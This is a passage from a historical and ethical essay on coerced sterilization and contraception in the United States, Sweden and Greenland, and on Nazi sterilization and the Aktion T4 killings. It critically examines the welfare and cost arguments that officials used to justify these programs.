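None of these figures measured the lives that the operations prevented. Laughlin boasted in the *Birth Control Review* that after 15,156 operations nobody had pointed to a single "eugenical error", meaning a case in which the children would probably have been a credit to the state. The operations had prevented any such children from being born, so nobody could point to them.

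### What was false

Carrie Buck gave birth to her daughter Vivian before she was sterilized. Witnesses judged Vivian mentally deficient when she was less than eight months old. She made her school's honor roll in 1931 and died the next year, according to Wikipedia's *Buck v. Bell*. Officials had treated the pregnancy as proof of Carrie Buck's immorality, but according to the Centennial Archive, it resulted from a rape.

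Even the witnesses against Carrie Buck and her mother had not called them imbeciles. Priddy put their mental ages at nine and nearly eight, which made them "morons", then a milder classification than "imbecile". Lombardo concluded that Carrie, her mother and Vivian were not feeble-minded at all.

Lombardo also discovered why Buck's defence was so weak. Her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had been one of the Colony's first directors and was a boyhood friend of Strode, who argued the state's side. As a director, Whitehead had recommended or moved to approve more than two dozen sterilizations. At the trial he called no witnesses to challenge the eugenic theory. Lombardo describes the arrangement as collusion among Whitehead, Strode and Priddy to ensure that the law survived.

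The genetics was wrong too. "Feeble-mindedness" was a label for many different conditions, and sometimes only for poverty or for behaviour that officials disliked. Even if a single recessive gene had caused all of it, sterilization would have worked very slowly. A recessive gene causes a condition only in people who inherit it from both parents, so most copies of a rare one are in healthy carriers. Let q₀ be the gene's share of all copies in the population at the start. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, q₀² of them have the condition. If every affected person is sterilized before having children, the gene's share after n generations is

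qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n × q₀)

Suppose 1 percent of people have the condition, so that q₀ is 0.1. After two generations, the gene's share is 0.083 and about 0.7 percent of people still have the condition. According to a 1915 report to Virginia's legislature, comprehensive sterilization could wipe out feeble-mindedness in two generations. Reducing the condition to 0.1 percent of people would take about 22. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations like these in 1917, ten years before Holmes wrote his opinion.

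### If the facts had been true

Suppose that Carrie Buck's children really would have inherited a serious disability, and that Virginia would have struggled to pay for their care. The article *Defending eugenics* concedes that the evidence in the case was flimsy but finds the moral principles behind the decision defensible. On this charitable reading, a state may force surgery on people who cannot make competent choices if the surgery involves little pain or danger and either makes them better off or prevents them from having children who are likely to do significant harm to future people.

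These conditions would not have justified the operation on Carrie Buck, even on the facts we are supposing. Virginia planned to release her because she could support herself, and a woman who can hold a job and run her own life can usually decide whether she wants children. The case for deciding on someone's behalf is stronger if she cannot understand what pregnancy is. Even then, the operation should be for her sake, and only after less permanent methods have failed. If preventing harm to others were enough to justify sterilization, her competence would not matter, and the state could also sterilize competent people whose children would be expensive.

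In practice, supporters could justify sterilization without claiming that a patient's condition was hereditary. Fred Butler, who oversaw more than 5,500 sterilizations at Sonoma, said in 1930 that his staff practically ignored heredity because feeble-minded mothers could rarely care for children properly. Fred Clark, at Stockton State Hospital, believed that vasectomies improved men's mental health. California's 1909 law let superintendents like these operate whenever they and a state official agreed that it would benefit an inmate's "physical, mental or moral condition". Wellerstein concludes that many of the doctors were mistaken about what was good for individual patients, and that better science about heredity would not have been enough to stop them.

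Judges later made the same shift. Sherlock describes an Ohio judge who ordered the sterilization of Nora Ann Simpson, a young woman, partly because the county was short of welfare funds. An Oregon court upheld a law for sterilizing people whose mental illness or disability would leave them unable to care for a child. Claims that welfare funds are short or that someone could not care for a child may sometimes be true, so correcting the errors about heredity could not protect everyone from sterilization.

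The requirement that sterilization benefit the patient protected one person in Utah, where the state supreme court upheld the sterilization law but cancelled an order because officials had not shown that the operation would benefit the individual. Virginia's courts accepted release from the Colony as a benefit, so the same requirement protected no one there.

### Skinner v. Oklahoma and the law today

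In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilizing people with three convictions for certain felonies. Jack Skinner, who challenged the law, had been convicted of stealing chickens and of two armed robberies. The law exempted embezzlers, and the Court held in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* that the state could not treat them differently from other thieves without evidence that their traits differed in heritability. Justice William O. Douglas called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". But the decision rested on unequal treatment and left *Buck v. Bell* in place. Douglas distinguished the two cases by repeating Holmes's point that sterilized patients could leave the institution and make room for others.

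States therefore went on sterilizing patients. Wellerstein gives a national total of 63,643 operations from 1907 to 1964, including 20,108 in California, but warns that many others probably went unreported. California's annual number fell by 80 percent between 1951 and 1952, after Butler retired and the state took control from local superintendents, but hardly anyone noticed the decline. Virginia continued until 1972 and sterilized more than 8,300 people in total.

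The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*, although Encyclopedia.com's *Buck v. Bell* says later decisions have "all but expressly abrogated" it. Forced sterilization is still legal in parts of the country, as *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* notes, and many states allow a judge to authorize it for a disabled person under guardianship. Federal programs have tighter rules because of *Relf v. Weinberger*, a 1974 case in which a federal court found that officials had threatened to withdraw poor people's welfare benefits unless they accepted sterilization.

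North Carolina created the first program to compensate sterilization victims in 2013, and Virginia followed in 2015, paying $25,000 each. California later set aside $4.5 million for payments of at least $15,000 each. Beam (2023), in *California is trying to pay reparations to the victims of forced sterilization*, reported that about 600 victims were thought to be alive. After a year of searching, the state had received 310 applications and approved 51.

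## Sweden and Greenland: birth control imposed by welfare states

Between 1935 and 1975 Swedish doctors performed nearly 63,000 sterilizations under laws that had broad support in parliament. In the 1960s doctors in Greenland's Danish-run health service began fitting women with contraceptive coils, and by the end of 1970 about half of Greenlandic women of childbearing age had one. Thousands of Swedes and an unknown number of Greenlanders had not agreed to the procedure, or had agreed only because the consequences of refusing would have been too severe.

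The American laws behind *Buck v. Bell* grew out of prisons and crowded asylums. Sweden and Denmark were democracies building generous welfare states, and the authorities that housed, schooled and treated people also tried to limit how many children some of those people had.

### Sweden's laws of 1934 and 1941

According to *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935–1975*, the final report of a government inquiry (1997 års steriliseringsutredning, 2000), Sweden's 1934 sterilization law applied only to people whom officials considered incapable of understanding what sterilization meant, and doctors could operate on them without consent. A parliamentary committee later recalled that there had been misgivings about the bill, but that the advantages of settling the matter quickly had seemed too great to justify waiting (Riksdag, 1941).

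The 1941 law extended sterilization to people who could decide for themselves, provided they applied or consented in writing. It kept the exception for people who supposedly could not decide, and it listed three grounds:

- **Medical.** A woman had an illness, defect or weakness that would make pregnancy a serious danger to her life or health.
- **Eugenic.** A man or woman was likely to pass on mental illness, mental deficiency, or some other serious disease or defect.
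- **Social.** A man or woman was plainly unfit to bring up children because of mental illness, mental deficiency or an "asocial way of life".

Only the medical ground was about the patient's own welfare. The social ground did not depend on heredity at all.

The National Board of Health ruled on sterilization applications and urged institutions and local boards to submit enough of them. Its 1947 guidance claimed that sterilizing the "feeble-minded" would greatly reduce their number within a couple of generations, although Gunnar Dahlberg, the head of Sweden's institute for racial biology, had expressed doubts earlier in the decade. In 1948 the board warned that many cases were not hereditary, and that some people sterilized as feeble-minded when young had reached normal intelligence a few years later. Yet the 1947 guidance stayed unchanged until 1975.

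### The Myrdals: a state that pays for children

Sweden's birth rate was falling in the 1930s. The sociologist Alva Myrdal and her husband, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, proposed a remedy in *The Crisis in the Population Question* (1934), which Bryan Fanning discusses in a 2021 essay in the Dublin Review of Books. The Myrdals wanted the state to take over much of the cost of having children, through better public housing and through childcare that would let mothers keep their jobs. They also wanted to "root out all types of physical and mental inferiority within the population".

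These two proposals were linked. The Myrdals argued that an industrial society needed better "human material" than peasant farming, which had offered more useful work for disabled people. A community that pays to raise children has an interest in their growing up healthy and productive, and so in who their parents are. Help for families would also make it easier for people the Myrdals thought were unfit parents to have more children, and Alva Myrdal argued in *Nation and Family* (1941) that this called for some corrective.

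The Myrdals proposed starting with persuasion. Doctors and social workers would advise unfit parents to accept sterilization, and the state would offer them free contraception and abortion. If pressure failed, the Myrdals thought parliament should consider letting the authorities sterilize legally competent people "even against their will". Sterilization would be compulsory for people who could not make a rational decision. The Myrdals were more cautious about some diagnoses, and thought too little was known about the causes of schizophrenia to justify compulsion.

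The Myrdals were right that a state that pays for schools has an interest in the number of pupils, but having an interest in a choice doesn't give anyone the right to make it. A state that pays for mountain rescue has an interest in who goes climbing, but that doesn't entitle it to injure people so that they can't climb. The Myrdals also believed that many of the parents they considered unfit had problems caused by their surroundings. Better housing and childcare were supposed to improve those surroundings, so it made little sense to sterilize people before finding out whether the reforms helped them.

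The social reformer Sidney Webb had made a similar argument in Britain in 1910. He wanted more generous care for healthy mothers and an end to "the continued procreation of the feeble-minded at the public expense". Britain built a welfare state too, but never passed a sterilization law. The journalist Maciej Zaremba, whose articles shaped the Swedish debate in 1997, argues in *Rasren i välfärden* that the Nordic welfare parties were the keenest on sterilization, whereas Britain's Labour Party blocked such proposals. But Sweden's other parties also voted for the laws.

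### Requested, pressured and forced operations

To estimate how many people had really consented, two researchers working for the Swedish inquiry read a sample of 1,074 applications. The inquiry then applied the percentages they found to all operations from 1935 to 1975.

| How the operation came about | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| The person freely asked for it | Just over 31,000 |
| Force, or conditions close to force | About 21,000 |
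| Consent, with signs of persuasion or pressure | Just under 6,000 |
| Impossible to tell from the file | Just over 4,000 |

About 9 percent of the operations took place without consent. In another 24 percent, the patient had formally applied or agreed, but in circumstances close to force. Some institutions would not discharge patients until they accepted sterilization, and officials made it a condition for an abortion, permission to marry or certain benefits. A woman who must choose between sterilization and staying in an institution has no acceptable way to refuse, but people at the time generally regarded these operations as voluntary because the patient could say no.

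Relatives had little power to stop a sterilization. The law let them comment where possible, but the Board of Health explained that an application could proceed even if a husband or father refused. Fanning describes Maria Nordin, a teenager at a reform school whose headmistress and doctor had her sterilized in 1943 for supposed genetic inferiority. She had fallen behind in class because she was near-sighted, but the school doctor classified her as feeble-minded without checking her eyes.

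The inquiry lists several motives for sterilization besides the patient's health, including concern for the future child and for children already in the family, fear that the population's inherited quality would decline, and the cost to the municipality. Local poor-relief and child-welfare boards could apply to have someone sterilized, even when the local authority expected to pay for that person's future child.

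For four decades, until a new law in 1976, Sweden pressed sterilization on some people while withholding it from others who wanted it. Fanning's figure of more than 60,000 women forcibly sterilized is roughly the total for all operations, including the half or so that patients had wanted and the 7 percent performed on men. Coercion was most common before 1955, while voluntary requests predominated in the last 10 to 15 years of the period. Forum för levande historia, a Swedish public agency, points out that it was also hard to get sterilized by choice. After the 1976 law let people aged 25 or over be sterilized without official permission, the number of operations rose from an average of about 1,500 a year to more than 8,000.

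In 1947 Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public authorities, criticized institutions for making sterilization a condition of discharge. The inquiry found no sign that parliament or the government acted on the criticism beyond asking other authorities for comments. In 1950 a scandal over one institution, Bodaborg, reached the press. Operations on institutional patients then fell sharply, and the inquiry judged that the scandal probably contributed. Democratic scrutiny did some good, but it came after the worst years, and parliament did not replace the 1941 law until 1975.

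### The coil campaign in Greenland

After the Second World War, Denmark set out to modernize Greenland, then its colony. The official inquiry *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991* (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) traces the birth control campaign to these reforms. In 1950 tuberculosis caused about a third of all deaths in Greenland, 15 percent of babies died before their first birthday, and men lived to 32 on average. The commission that planned the reforms was much more worried about deaths than about births, and it wanted better homes, schools and hospitals.

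Greenlanders' health improved and their population grew quickly. In 1953 Greenland became a Danish county, which gave Greenlanders formal equality with other citizens. After 1964 officials in Copenhagen came to see such fast population growth as a problem because it threatened their targets for living standards. They and some doctors also worried about young single mothers and women with many children. In 1965 the Greenland Council, a policy body with Danish and Greenlandic members, started a large family-planning programme that provided information and made contraception easier to get.

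Several doctors thought the existing methods of birth control were unsuitable for Greenlanders, and some considered the coil more effective. A woman also could not simply stop using it, which was convenient for planners. Erik Rosen, a Danish doctor, tested coils in Greenland in 1966 and 1967. The Danish health authorities then approved them for use there, on stricter conditions than they had set in Denmark.

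According to *Hour of reckoning for colonial crimes*, an article on the website JusticeInfo, the official inquiry documents 4,070 women with coils by the end of 1970. Nobody knows the total after that, because the method of keeping statistics changed. Many accounts give a figure of about 4,500, which is an estimate of how many women had coils. International IDEA's *Denmark* (2025) applies it to women who received coils without information or consent, but the number who did not consent is unknown.

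Births roughly halved within a few years. Some women probably wanted fewer children, so coercion did not cause all of this decline. In December 1969 Greenland's chief medical officer presented the falling birth figures along with the number of coils fitted, and political concern about population growth quickly faded.

### Why fewer births helped the planners

To see how births affected the targets, suppose the government builds 100 homes a year, each for four people. If the population grows by 300 a year, 75 of the new homes go to the extra people and only 25 replace bad housing. If growth falls to 100 a year, 75 homes can replace bad housing, so the government clears the slums three times as fast for the same money. The same applies to school places and hospital beds.

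The factual assumptions behind this argument were largely sound, since the population was growing fast and fewer births did ease the pressure. The argument did not depend on bad genetics or on a belief that the children would have miserable lives. Better information would therefore not have protected the women. The planners left out the harm to women who were fitted with coils against their will, and they didn't treat consent as a firm limit on what doctors could do.

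The commitment to better services was part of the reason to limit births. If the government had left Greenlanders to house and school themselves, it would have had no building programme to protect from population growth. Good intentions towards a population can therefore create a motive for keeping it small, though this is not an argument against building homes.

Democracy gave Greenlanders limited protection. From 1953 they elected two of the 179 members of the Danish parliament. In 1970 their own provincial council approved a proposal to let 15- to 17-year-olds receive contraceptive guidance without their parents' consent. *Dinamarca indemnizará a groenlandesas víctimas de la implantación de espirales anticonceptivas* (Garde, 2026) reports that defenders of the campaign point out that the Greenlandic authorities did not oppose it and that it aimed to reduce unwanted pregnancies. The authorities'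 lack of opposition is relevant to who shares the blame, but it does not show that any particular girl agreed to a coil, because a council cannot consent for her.

### What the women reported

Jensen and colleagues collected accounts from 354 women, who described 488 occasions on which they had received contraception, mostly coils or hormone injections. Nearly all were between 12 and 37 at the time, and one was younger than 12. Because the women came forward themselves, their accounts can't show how common coercion was among everyone who had a coil.

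Until the end of September 1973, doctors in Greenland needed a parent's consent before giving contraception to anyone under 18. Women described 54 occasions up to 1972 when they were given contraception there before turning 18, and they recalled their own or a parent's agreement on only 8 of those occasions. The chief medical officer had asked for parental consent in writing, but the researchers found no consent forms in the health archives and could not tell whether someone had thrown them away or doctors had never asked for them.

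Three surviving coil registers list 17 girls under 15 who were fitted with coils before 19 March 1975. At least seven of them had never been pregnant. The responsible Danish ministries believed at the time that fitting a coil in a girl under 15 could be a crime, because it might assist sex with a child, but no court ever ruled on the question. Eight women told the inquiry that they received a coil before they turned 15, when they were not sexually active. They had no immediate need for contraception, so their cases are hard to explain as a response to what they wanted.

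A coil is reversible in principle, unlike most sterilizations, but some women had trouble getting a doctor to remove theirs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Women This Week* reports that 349 of 410 cases described in the inquiry involved later health complications. Some women were never able to have children.

### Apologies and compensation

Sweden's compensation law, which took effect on 1 July 1999, pays 175,000 kronor to people sterilized against their will. The government's proposal, *Ersättning av staten till steriliserade i vissa fall*, also covered certain typical situations and cases of undue influence or negligence by an authority, so having signed an application for sterilization did not automatically rule out a claim. By the end of February 2000, about 1,700 people had applied for compensation, and the board had approved 584 of the 662 cases it had decided.

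Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologized to the Greenlandic women on 24 September 2025 in Nuuk, Greenland's capital. She acknowledged that Denmark had wronged them because they were Greenlanders. On 27 August 2026 the Danish parliament voted 100 to 10 to pay each victim 300,000 kroner, about $46,500.

Women qualify for compensation if they received contraceptive devices or treatments without informed consent while Denmark ran Greenland's health care, according to All Things Nordic's *Denmark Approved Compensation for Greenlandic Women Subjected to Contraception Without Consent* (2026). The law covers 1960 to 1991 because Greenland took over its health service on 1 January 1992. The Greenlandic authorities are investigating whether the practice continued after that and have set aside 4.5 million kroner for possible payments.

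A separate lawsuit by 143 women is still pending. Garde reports that they are seeking 43 million kroner from the Danish state for violating their human rights, and that the case should reach court in 2027. That is about 300,000 kroner each, the same as the payment under the new law, but a court could also rule on whether the state acted illegally.

### The dispute over genocide

In 2024 Múte B. Egede, then Greenland's prime minister, called the campaign genocide. That year his government asked four experts to examine the human rights questions, using the United Nations genocide convention of 1948. The convention counts measures intended to prevent births within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as genocide only if the people responsible intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part.

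The experts could not agree, and two of them, Jonas Christoffersen and Jensine Nedergaard (Okkels 2026, *Var det folkedrab?*), left to write their own report. They found no evidence that any authority or health worker had intended to destroy the Greenlandic population or a significant part of it, and concluded there had been no genocide. Greenland published both reports on 28 August 2026, one day after the compensation vote.

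The remaining two experts did not decide either way because they could not establish intent from the contraception cases alone. They recommended studying those cases together with other Danish practices that had affected Greenlandic families. But they found it "difficult to imagine circumstances" in which trying to substantially reduce a single ethnic group's population could not amount to an intent to destroy part of it, according to AP's *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls constituted genocide* (2026).

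Planners concerned with living standards could still have intended to shrink the group as a means to another end, such as saving money on housing. But slowing a population's growth is not the same as reducing its size, and preventing future members from being born is not obviously the same as destroying part of the group. The records that Jensen and colleagues describe show that planners wanted slower growth, though by 1969 some officials had begun to treat the size of the population as a problem in itself. This evidence does not prove genocide. The case for that charge would be stronger if researchers found that officials wanted fewer Greenlanders as an end in itself or wanted the group to decline.

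Greenland's government accepted only the undecided report. It said an expert had found that the other report did not meet recognized scientific standards, although B.T.'s *Grønlands regering* (2026) notes that both had been peer reviewed. The government has not taken a position on whether there was genocide and plans to set up a reconciliation commission.

Cyprus Mail's *Forced birth control in Greenland ‘did not constitute genocide’* (2026) wrongly presents both reports as rejecting the charge of genocide. Both reports do find, as the article says, that giving women contraception without valid consent violated their right to respect for private life. That violation does not depend on what anyone intended for Greenlanders as a group.

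## Germany, 1933–1945: from sterilization to killing

Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 people, roughly three times as many as the United States and Sweden combined. From 1939 it also killed psychiatric patients, which neither of those countries did. The officials and doctors responsible defended these policies partly as mercy and partly as a way to save money. German writers had been combining these arguments since the 1890s.

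### Mercy and cost in Binding and Hoche

In 1895 the philosophy student Adolf Jost called for a legal "right to die". He argued that this would be compassionate to the seriously ill and that their lives offered little benefit, according to T4-Denkmal's *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«*.

The jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche went further in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (Binding and Hoche, 1920). Binding asked whether some lives have permanently lost all value "for the bearer of that life and for society". He thus combined a person's own welfare and their burden on others in a single question.

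Binding, who died while the essay was in press, rested much of his case on consent. In the second German edition, *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens* (Binding and Hoche, 1922), he argued that the law should permit killing a dying person who understood the situation and asked for death. He was more hesitant about unconscious people who would wake only to terrible misery, but thought the law should be able to leave the killer unpunished if the killing later proved justified.

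Both of these proposals appeal to mercy. Binding also wanted to permit the killing of people he called "incurable idiots", but here the appeal to mercy fails, because he wrote that they had no will either to live or to die and did not find their lives unbearable. He considered them a terrible burden on their families and on society, and saw no legal, social, moral or religious reason to forbid killing them.

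This conflicts with Binding's own rules. He insisted that a killing must be a deliverance for the person who dies, and that nobody may override a will to live, even in the sickest and most useless person. He ruled out killing a mentally disabled person who was happy. To fit the most severely disabled under these rules, he assumed they would want to die if they could understand their condition, an outsider's guess they had no way to contradict.

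Binding proposed several safeguards. Relatives or guardians, not the state, would have to apply, a mother who cared for her child herself could object, and two doctors and a lawyer would all have to agree. But he played down the risk of mistakes with arguments that could be used to defend killing anybody. He wrote that humanity loses so many people through error that one more or less hardly counts, and that a patient who might have recovered could have suffered later anyway.

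Hoche, who wrote the medical half, rejected pity as a reason for killing people he called "mentally dead". He thought they had no clear ideas or feelings and no self-awareness, and argued that pity was misplaced because they did not suffer. He also argued that they could not claim a right to live, so killing them would not violate any such claim.

Hoche argued from cost instead. He surveyed German institutions and found that care for an "idiot" cost an average of 1,300 marks a year. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 such people lived in institutions and assumed a lifespan of 50 years. He did not calculate the total, but his figures imply 65,000 marks per person and between 1.3 and 1.95 billion marks in all. He called these people "ballast existences" and compared Germany after the First World War to a difficult expedition with no room for members who could not do their share.

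Hoche's argument would work on the total view if he were right that the patients had no inner life. A life without experiences has a welfare level of zero, so ending it takes no welfare from the person, and even a small saving to others would justify the killing on that view. The argument therefore depends on knowing that a patient has no inner life. Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, quotes Hoche's assurance that doctors could rely on the "hundred-percent certainty of correct selection". Hoche offered no evidence that anyone could be so certain about people who could not describe their own experience.

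### The sterilization law of July 1933

The Nazi government passed its sterilization law less than six months after Hitler took power. The *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933) allowed doctors to sterilize anyone with a hereditary disease whose children would very probably have serious physical or mental defects. It listed eight such diseases:

- congenital mental deficiency
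- schizophrenia
- manic depression
- hereditary epilepsy
- Huntington's chorea
- hereditary blindness
- hereditary deafness
- serious hereditary deformity

Chronic alcoholism was a ninth ground, with no requirement that it be hereditary.

Patients could apply to be sterilized, but public health doctors and the heads of hospitals, nursing homes and prisons could also apply to have them sterilized. A hereditary health court made up of a judge, a public health doctor and a second doctor trained in eugenics then decided. If the court approved an application from someone other than the patient, the operation had to go ahead even if the patient refused, and the police could use force.

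As in Virginia, the hearing covered only whether a person met the legal test, which did not include whether the person's children would have lives worth living. A court could order the sterilization of a blind man because his children might be blind, however well he or they might live.

According to LaChat's *Utilitarian Reasoning in Nazi Medical Policy* (1975), supporters of the law claimed that people with hereditary defects were a burden on society and would overwhelm the "valuable strata" within three generations. They also presented the law as an act of brotherly love and concern for the welfare of future generations.

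In *Conceptualising Eugenics and Racial Hygiene as Public Health Theory and Practice*, Weindling (2018) writes that the psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin, who advised on the law, drew on American, Danish and Swiss practice. Weindling puts the number of people sterilized at 375,000 or more and estimates that complications killed about 5,000 of them. In 1937 the authorities also sterilized 385 "mixed-race" teenagers, although mixed ancestry was not one of the grounds listed in the law. The government largely suspended the program in 1939.

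### Aktion T4

In October 1939 Hitler signed an authorization for doctors to grant a "mercy death" to patients they judged incurable. He backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The program became known as Aktion T4, after its headquarters at Tiergartenstraße 4 in Berlin.

Bremer (2024) points out in *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer* that the authorization was deliberately not a law. She suggests this allowed the organizers to avoid bureaucracy, keep the program secret and escape a public dispute with the churches. It also meant patients had no hearing of any kind. Institutions filled in questionnaires about their patients and sent them to Berlin, where medical reviewers chose who would die. Staff took those patients, often through an intermediate institution, to one of six killing centres and gassed them with carbon monoxide.

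In the early 1990s, about 30,000 of the victims' files were found in the archives of the East German secret police. Researchers in Heidelberg analysed a random sample of 3,000 to find out how the reviewers had chosen victims. Bremer reports that the most important criterion they identified was whether a patient could do useful work.

Bremer studied children and teenagers at Uchtspringe, an institution in central Germany, and compared those who died in the program with those who survived it. Among patients aged 11 to 21, ability to work mattered most, almost regardless of how staff judged their behaviour. For younger children, the deciding factor was whether staff thought they could be educated. "Congenital feeble-mindedness" was the most common diagnosis in both groups, so the diagnosis alone cannot explain who died. Bremer cautions that one institution may not represent the whole country.

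This did not resemble mercy killing, because someone who cannot work may be content, and the reviewers were not looking for patients who wanted to die. The organizers also ignored most of the limits Binding had proposed, including the rule that the state must never take the initiative.

Families began to suspect what was happening. *Hitler had 200,000 disabled people killed*, an interview in CNE.news, describes relatives who were told that a patient had died of appendicitis, though the patient's appendix had been removed years earlier. Some filed murder complaints, which the authorities ignored. In 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, publicly condemned the killings, and on 24 August Hitler ordered a stop to them.

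Weindling calls this a "fake halt", because doctors went on killing children and concentration camp prisoners. Süß (2003), in *Regionalisierter Patientenmord und Vernichtung im Osten*, agrees that those killings continued but considers the end of the mass gassing of adult patients a real break. It surprised the organizers, who expected to resume soon. Karl Brandt, Hitler's commissioner for health, repeatedly asked Hitler to restart the program, but Hitler refused because he did not want to unsettle the public further while the war was going badly.

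The protests stopped one method of killing but did not protect patients for long. In August 1942 staff at the Hadamar institution began killing patients again, and other institutions starved patients or gave them fatal doses of drugs. Süß bases the figure for 1942 to 1945 on deaths in institutions beyond the number expected from pre-war rates. The last two figures in the table are older estimates, from *Estimates of “Euthanasia” Victims*.

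| Victims | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Patients gassed under Aktion T4 | 1940–1941 | 70,273 |
| Patients who died in the later, regional killings | 1942–1945 | 72,000–117,000 |
| Children in institutions | From 1939 | About 5,000 |
| Camp prisoners taken to the killing centres | From 1941 | About 20,000 |

Many T4 staff moved to Bełżec, Sobibor and Treblinka, the camps in occupied Poland where the Nazis murdered Jews with the same gas.

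### The Hartheim statistics

In 1945 American soldiers opened a locked filing cabinet at Hartheim, a killing centre in Austria, and found a bound ledger. It recorded month by month how many patients the T4 program had "disinfected", which meant killed. The total for 1940 was 35,224, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hartheim Register*. The final count was 70,273 people by 1 September 1941, a figure quoted in the title of Kammerhofer's *Die "Hartheimer Statistik"* (2005).

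The statisticians then worked out what these deaths had saved. They assumed that each patient would have cost 3.50 marks a day for another ten years, counting 360 days to the year:

70,273 × 3.50 × 3,600 = 885,439,800 marks

They also itemized the food that the dead would have eaten. German schoolbooks had prepared children to think this way. One problem gave the cost of an asylum as 6 million marks and asked how many 15,000-mark houses that money could have built (400).

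The statisticians counted only the money and food that the program freed for other people. They gave no value to the more than 700,000 years of life that, by their own assumption, it had taken. Under the total view, they would have had to count against the program the welfare the patients would have had, the patients' terror and their families' grief. A suffering score would have required a figure for how much the patients were suffering, and the calculation included none.

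This kind of score also rewards killing people with long lives ahead of them more than killing the dying, who would usually come first if the motive were mercy. At 3.50 marks a day, killing someone who would have lived another 40 years "saves" 50,400 marks, while killing someone with a month to live saves 105. Hoche had reasoned the same way when he wrote that the most severely disabled weighed most heavily on the public because they could live for decades.

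### How far welfare reasoning explains the killings

LaChat argues that utilitarian reasoning, especially the weighing of costs and benefits, helped corrupt German medicine. He thinks it appealed more to doctors and other professionals than to the general public. The Nazis dismissed utilitarianism as bourgeois but often used it to defend their policies. For example, in 1933 Professor Fetscher of Dresden supported sterilization by pointing to a family whose five disabled children had cost the community 58,000 marks.

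But LaChat treats any appeal to costs and benefits as a sign of utilitarianism. That test is too loose, because utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally. A judge whom LaChat quotes defined justice as whatever was useful to the German people, and the Hartheim statisticians left even German patients out of their sum, although counting them would have protected them. It is easy to exclude people in this way, because a total or an average can be calculated for any group an official chooses.

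Victor Brack, one of the organizers, claimed that the program had rested on "the ethical principle of sympathy". JewishGen, a Jewish genealogy website, pairs this claim with a reply from Michael Straight, who wrote that patients died "because they could no longer manufacture guns in return for the food they consumed". He added that the army needed their beds and that Nazi racial doctrine required their deaths. The selection criteria support Straight's claim that patients were killed because they could not work, but historians disagree about how much the other two motives mattered.

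Hans-Walter Schmuhl and Weindling both place the killings in the history of racial hygiene, the German version of eugenics. Weindling describes it as an attempt to cleanse heredity as doctors had learned to eliminate germs, which helps to explain the word "disinfected". Hitler believed that the sick were an economic burden and polluted the nation's "genetic treasury". But this doctrine does not easily explain why T4 spared patients who worked, since they could pass on the same genes as patients who did not. Preventing births also did not require killing patients, because the state could already confine or sterilize them. Racial doctrine better explains the separate operation against Jewish patients, whom T4 killed regardless of their ability to work.

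The historian Götz Aly argues that Brandt and the T4 planners revived the killing as part of their response to air raids, which filled hospitals with casualties. The government did need more hospital beds. In October 1941 it appointed a commissioner to manage asylums because it wanted to use some of them as hospitals. The historian Ernst Klee estimated that the killings had emptied 93,521 beds by the end of that year.

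Süß doubts that a central plan linked the hospital program to the later killings. The commissioner had little power, and the T4 office did not expect to resume killing before mid-1943. Süß gives a larger role to regional officials. Saxony's health authorities promoted the killings eagerly, while the official in charge of asylums in the Rhineland was critical of them. In his account, groups of patients competed for scarce beds, and Nazi ideas about human worth determined which groups lost. The shortage of beds cannot be the whole explanation, because a group of doctors around Hitler had been pressing for killings since 1935, four years before the war.

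Some doctors also wanted to advance their careers, and Volker Roelcke has concentrated on these perpetrators. Weindling describes how Carl Schneider, a professor of psychiatry at Heidelberg, studied 52 disabled children in his clinic to learn the difference between inherited and acquired disability. The program killed 21 of them so that he could compare their brains with his diagnoses. Lifton describes a T4 doctor, Friedrich Mennecke, who was proud that the regime honoured his work and exempted him from military service.

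As a young doctor, Hoche had considered giving a dying child morphine so that the child would die in hospital and he could examine the brain. He decided against it, but wrote that the killing would be right if the knowledge could later save many lives. This argument appeals to welfare, and Schneider could have used it.

The wish to save money therefore explains much more about how T4 worked than mercy does. Racial doctrine and contempt for people who could not work allowed the program's planners to count the savings and ignore the harm to the victims. The war added urgency, and ambitious doctors supplied the skills. A consistent utilitarian would have condemned the program on these facts, but would have had no objection in principle if Hoche had been right that the patients felt nothing.

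### Does sterilization lead to killing?

Germany sterilized disabled people before it killed them, but several other places sterilized people without going on to set up a program for killing patients. American states sterilized patients for more than 60 years and Sweden did so for 40. Denmark passed its sterilization law in 1929, and doctors in Zurich sterilized people on psychiatric grounds until 1970. These cases count against the claim that sterilization leads to killing, which the German sequence alone seems to support.

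Sterilization and killing did not rise and fall together under Nazi rule either. Weindling notes that Austria had relatively many killings of patients but fewer sterilizations. According to IHRA's *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2023), the Nazis also aimed to exterminate disabled people in the countries they occupied. This aim did not depend on years of earlier sterilization there.

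The idea of killing also predated the German law. Jost, Binding and Hoche had argued for it, and the biologist Ernst Haeckel had proposed a commission to decide which ill and deformed people should receive a painless poison. LaChat reports that Hitler spoke publicly in 1929 of killing 700,000 infants a year. Sterilization may have come first because it was easier to do openly, not because it gradually made people more willing to accept killing.

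Between the sterilization law and the gas chambers, Germans in power took several further steps:

1. They went from deciding who should have children to deciding which living people deserved food and care.
2. Hitler replaced a published law and court hearings with a secret authorization.
3. T4 built an organization to collect questionnaires, select patients, transport them and kill them.
4. The government went to war, which increased the demand for beds and food and made the killings easier to hide.
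5. The authorities refused to investigate when relatives reported murder.

Sterilization probably made some of these steps easier. It accustomed officials to registering disabled people and doctors to operating on them by force. It also spread the belief that some people were a biological and financial burden. The registration of disabled newborns had served the eugenics program, and from mid-1939 it could lead to a child's death.

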